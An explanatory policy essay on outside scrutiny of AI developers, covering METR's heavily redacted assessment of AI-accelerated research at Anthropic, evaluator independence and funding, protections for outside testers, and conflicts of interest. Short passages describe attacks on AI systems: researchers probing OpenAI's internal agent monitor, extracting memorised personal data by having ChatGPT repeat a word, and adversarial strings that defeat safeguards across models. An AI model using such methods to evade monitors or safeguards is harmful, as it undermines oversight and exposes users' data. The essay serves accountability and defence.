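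The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning models and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues looked for work on systems in use by searching the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight high-risk areas. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The last two columns of the table adjust for the universities' larger output (3,578 papers, compared with the companies' 1,527).

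| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
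| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Companies published least on copyright, commercial uses and effects on behaviour. None of the behaviour papers, from either group, covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Only four papers in the collection were about moderating and filtering system output, although most chatbot users depend on those safeguards.

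Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. The adjusted figures only partly fit that explanation. Companies write about medicine and misinformation much less often than universities do, but they write about behaviour about as often and accuracy twice as often. Universities have no product to protect, so their neglect of behaviour probably has another cause. One possible cause, which Strauss and colleagues also stress, is that outsiders can't see how people use these systems.

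The count is rough. Its medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The count also left out system cards, the documents developers release with new models, and companies' unpublished research.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Only OpenAI has the conversations, so nobody else could have produced this estimate or can check it.

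### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what a developer will let outsiders see. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, models could gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse the data.

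METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

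METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

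Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that important evidence was missing and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

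Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In November, by contrast, readers could follow the argument based on the benchmark index but had to trust METR on much of the rest.

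### Public and private versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report after reading both the public version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

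METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was correct on that measure, but it could have led readers to think the company was well short of a doubling. Only someone who had seen the private version could point this out.

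METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the company might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in its own policy. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

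METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey with crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model wasn't capable enough.

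Supporters of voluntary access can rightly point out that Anthropic opened its records to critics and let them publish an unwelcome verdict, though no American law required it to. Supporters of legally required access can rightly reply that Anthropic also decided which evidence the public could use to check that verdict. METR's access made the public better informed than the risk reports alone would have, but the public still can't tell whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

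### What the September pledges add

METR did most of this work after Amodei and Altman promised in September to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's access had begun and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

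At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR's *Updates* page reports that the two found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Evaluators with ongoing access could check whether such fixes work.

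METR lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors over the questions they ask, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check for that reason, and also because it has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

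Gyges wrote before the November assessment, in which METR showed that it was willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. METR also has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. But it still depends on developers for access, and it has said that it could lose some of that access if it criticises redactions. The outside auditors whom companies must hire under the White House accord will have more reason to be cautious, because the companies will also be paying them.

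### Which secrets deserve protection

Anthropic had a safety reason as well as a commercial one for its redactions. If AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing everything METR saw might make the danger worse, because a description of the training methods that work best would help other developers speed up too, including those with weaker safeguards.

Companies also have much of the expertise. Strauss and colleagues counted more citations by other researchers to Google DeepMind's generative AI papers than to those of the top four universities combined. Developers can examine training runs that no university could afford to repeat. They also invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI gave external testers early versions of GPT-5 to check for deception and for the ability to hack or help with laboratory work.

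Each outsider with access to a company's secrets is another person who could leak or lose them. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR, an outside evaluator, used to access public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A successful attack on an evaluator that held several developers' training methods could do more damage than an attack on any one developer.

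These are good reasons for secrecy, but they apply to particular kinds of information, and a developer can usually release something useful about each.

| Information | Harm from publishing it | What the developer could still release |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and detailed forecasts | Competitors could copy them and speed up | Conclusions to the public; details to officials in confidence |
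| Working ways to defeat a safeguard or make a weapon | Attackers could use them | How serious the flaw is and whether a fix worked |
| Security arrangements | Thieves could steal the model's weights | An evaluator's verdict on whether the defences are adequate |
| Users' conversations | People would lose their privacy | Totals, and anonymised samples for approved researchers |

None of this justifies hiding whether a company ran a promised test, how many attempts it made, whether a model crossed a threshold, who paid the evaluators or which questions the company withdrew. Anthropic regards information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, but a competitor would learn very little about how to train a model from the rounded percentage Anthropic uses for safety.

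Some safety failures need to stay secret only until they are fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its answers. Disclosing this while the filters were off would have told attackers which platforms to target. Once the filters were on, the main remaining reason to keep quiet was embarrassment, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse in its August report.

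Withholding evidence from the public is also different from withholding it from lawmakers. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chairman of the British committee that identified ten gaps in the country's AI law, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. A week later White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

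Byrne has the better argument, since a danger from publication doesn't rule out confidential disclosure. Anthropic could fairly worry that a committee would leak. Members could instead read the report in a secure room without taking copies. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and everything else it knows on the subject. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.)

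### Protecting uninvited testers

Developers choose their official evaluators, but anyone can find a flaw. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it output text it had memorised in training, including people's email addresses and phone numbers. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Less experienced testers might not know whom to tell, or keep quiet for fear of a ban or a lawsuit.

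Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system for such discoveries, based on the way security researchers report software bugs. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The tester fills in a standard report, which gives the model and version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and who could suffer from it.
2. The developer promises in advance not to sue or ban testers who follow published rules, for example by viewing no more private data than they need to prove the flaw exists.
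3. A shared centre forwards the report to every company whose systems may have the same flaw, and coordinates when the details become public.

Sharing reports of flaws matters because a flaw often affects more than one model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small open models. The same strings worked, less reliably, on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A tester who reported such a string only to OpenAI would have left the other two companies' chatbots exposed.

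A developer can withdraw its promise not to sue, so a law would protect testers better. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. But companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover tests for bias or bad medical advice. A law would also have to address account bans, which can end a study without a lawsuit.

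Companies might reasonably fear receiving many worthless reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for bug reports after receiving too many false ones written with AI. A shared centre could help by checking that each flaw can be reproduced before forwarding the report, though it would need paid staff to do this.

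### Access by law

Government access to American models still depends mostly on companies' agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation see models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025) noted that no rules required developers to share models for evaluation. The European Commission can now require developers to do so, but that power doesn't extend to independent researchers.

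Strauss and colleagues suggest giving outsiders different levels of access to records of how deployed systems behave. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. The companies would add statistical noise to event logs to protect users' privacy. They would also get some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed, so that fear of being sued wouldn't give them a reason to record less.

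The EU already has a similar system for social media and other very large online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers apply to a national regulator, disclose their funding, and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. A platform that objects because this would expose trade secrets or weaken its security must suggest another way to answer the research question. The regulator then decides. A similar procedure for AI would let a university study emotional dependence on chatbots without the developer's approval.

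### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Even with access, an evaluator isn't independent if the developer pays it. Under a common fund, every large developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would assign evaluators and pay them a fixed fee. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. If developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year.

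The best evidence on how company control affects audits comes from pollution regulation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

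The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system, because the researchers changed several things at once. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, so rechecking audits of AI would be harder. A common fund wouldn't help if the body running it were friendly with the developers. An industry organisation that certified its own members' auditors could easily have that problem.

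Public research money can support work that neither developers nor an evaluation fund would pay for, such as studies of addiction or of languages that few paying customers speak. Researchers would still need computing power and access to models, so a grant should come with both. The people who award the grants also have to be independent.

### A research funder's chairman joins Anthropic

That last requirement caused a dispute in Britain in September 2026. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Matt Clifford, its chairman since 2022, had written the government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), published in January, also listed him as vice-chair of the AI Safety Institute's external advisory board.

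Clifford joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chairman. The Stack quoted his view that decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote that keeping both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA replied that the government had formally reviewed the arrangement and that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business that could create a conflict, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

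Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA on 7 September so that his new role at Anthropic wouldn't become a distraction, but Onwurah said that questions remained (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026), so he kept both posts for about two months.

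Nobody has shown that Clifford favoured Anthropic, and stepping back from particular decisions is a normal way to manage a conflict of interest. This works for a board member with one conflicting shareholding, but it works badly for the chairman of an agency that funds so much AI research, because he would have to miss much of its business. His staff would also know which company he worked for when they decided what to put before the board.

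British officials have used stricter rules in other cases. In June 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth became chairman of the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. From his first day, an agreement with the UK government restricted the investments he could hold. Former ministers must ask for official advice before they take outside jobs. UK government advice on Rishi Sunak's role as a senior adviser to Anthropic noted that 14 months had passed since he last saw privileged information as prime minister, and that he wouldn't advise on specific UK policy matters, but it warned that some of what he knew might still be current.

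A waiting period would also make sense for evaluators and research funders. For example, they could agree not to work for a developer for a year after judging its models or deciding on grants that affect it, and to report any talks about a job there immediately. Some good candidates would refuse those terms, since developers pay well and the field is small. Paying evaluators during the waiting period would make the rule easier to accept, and a shared fund could cover the cost.
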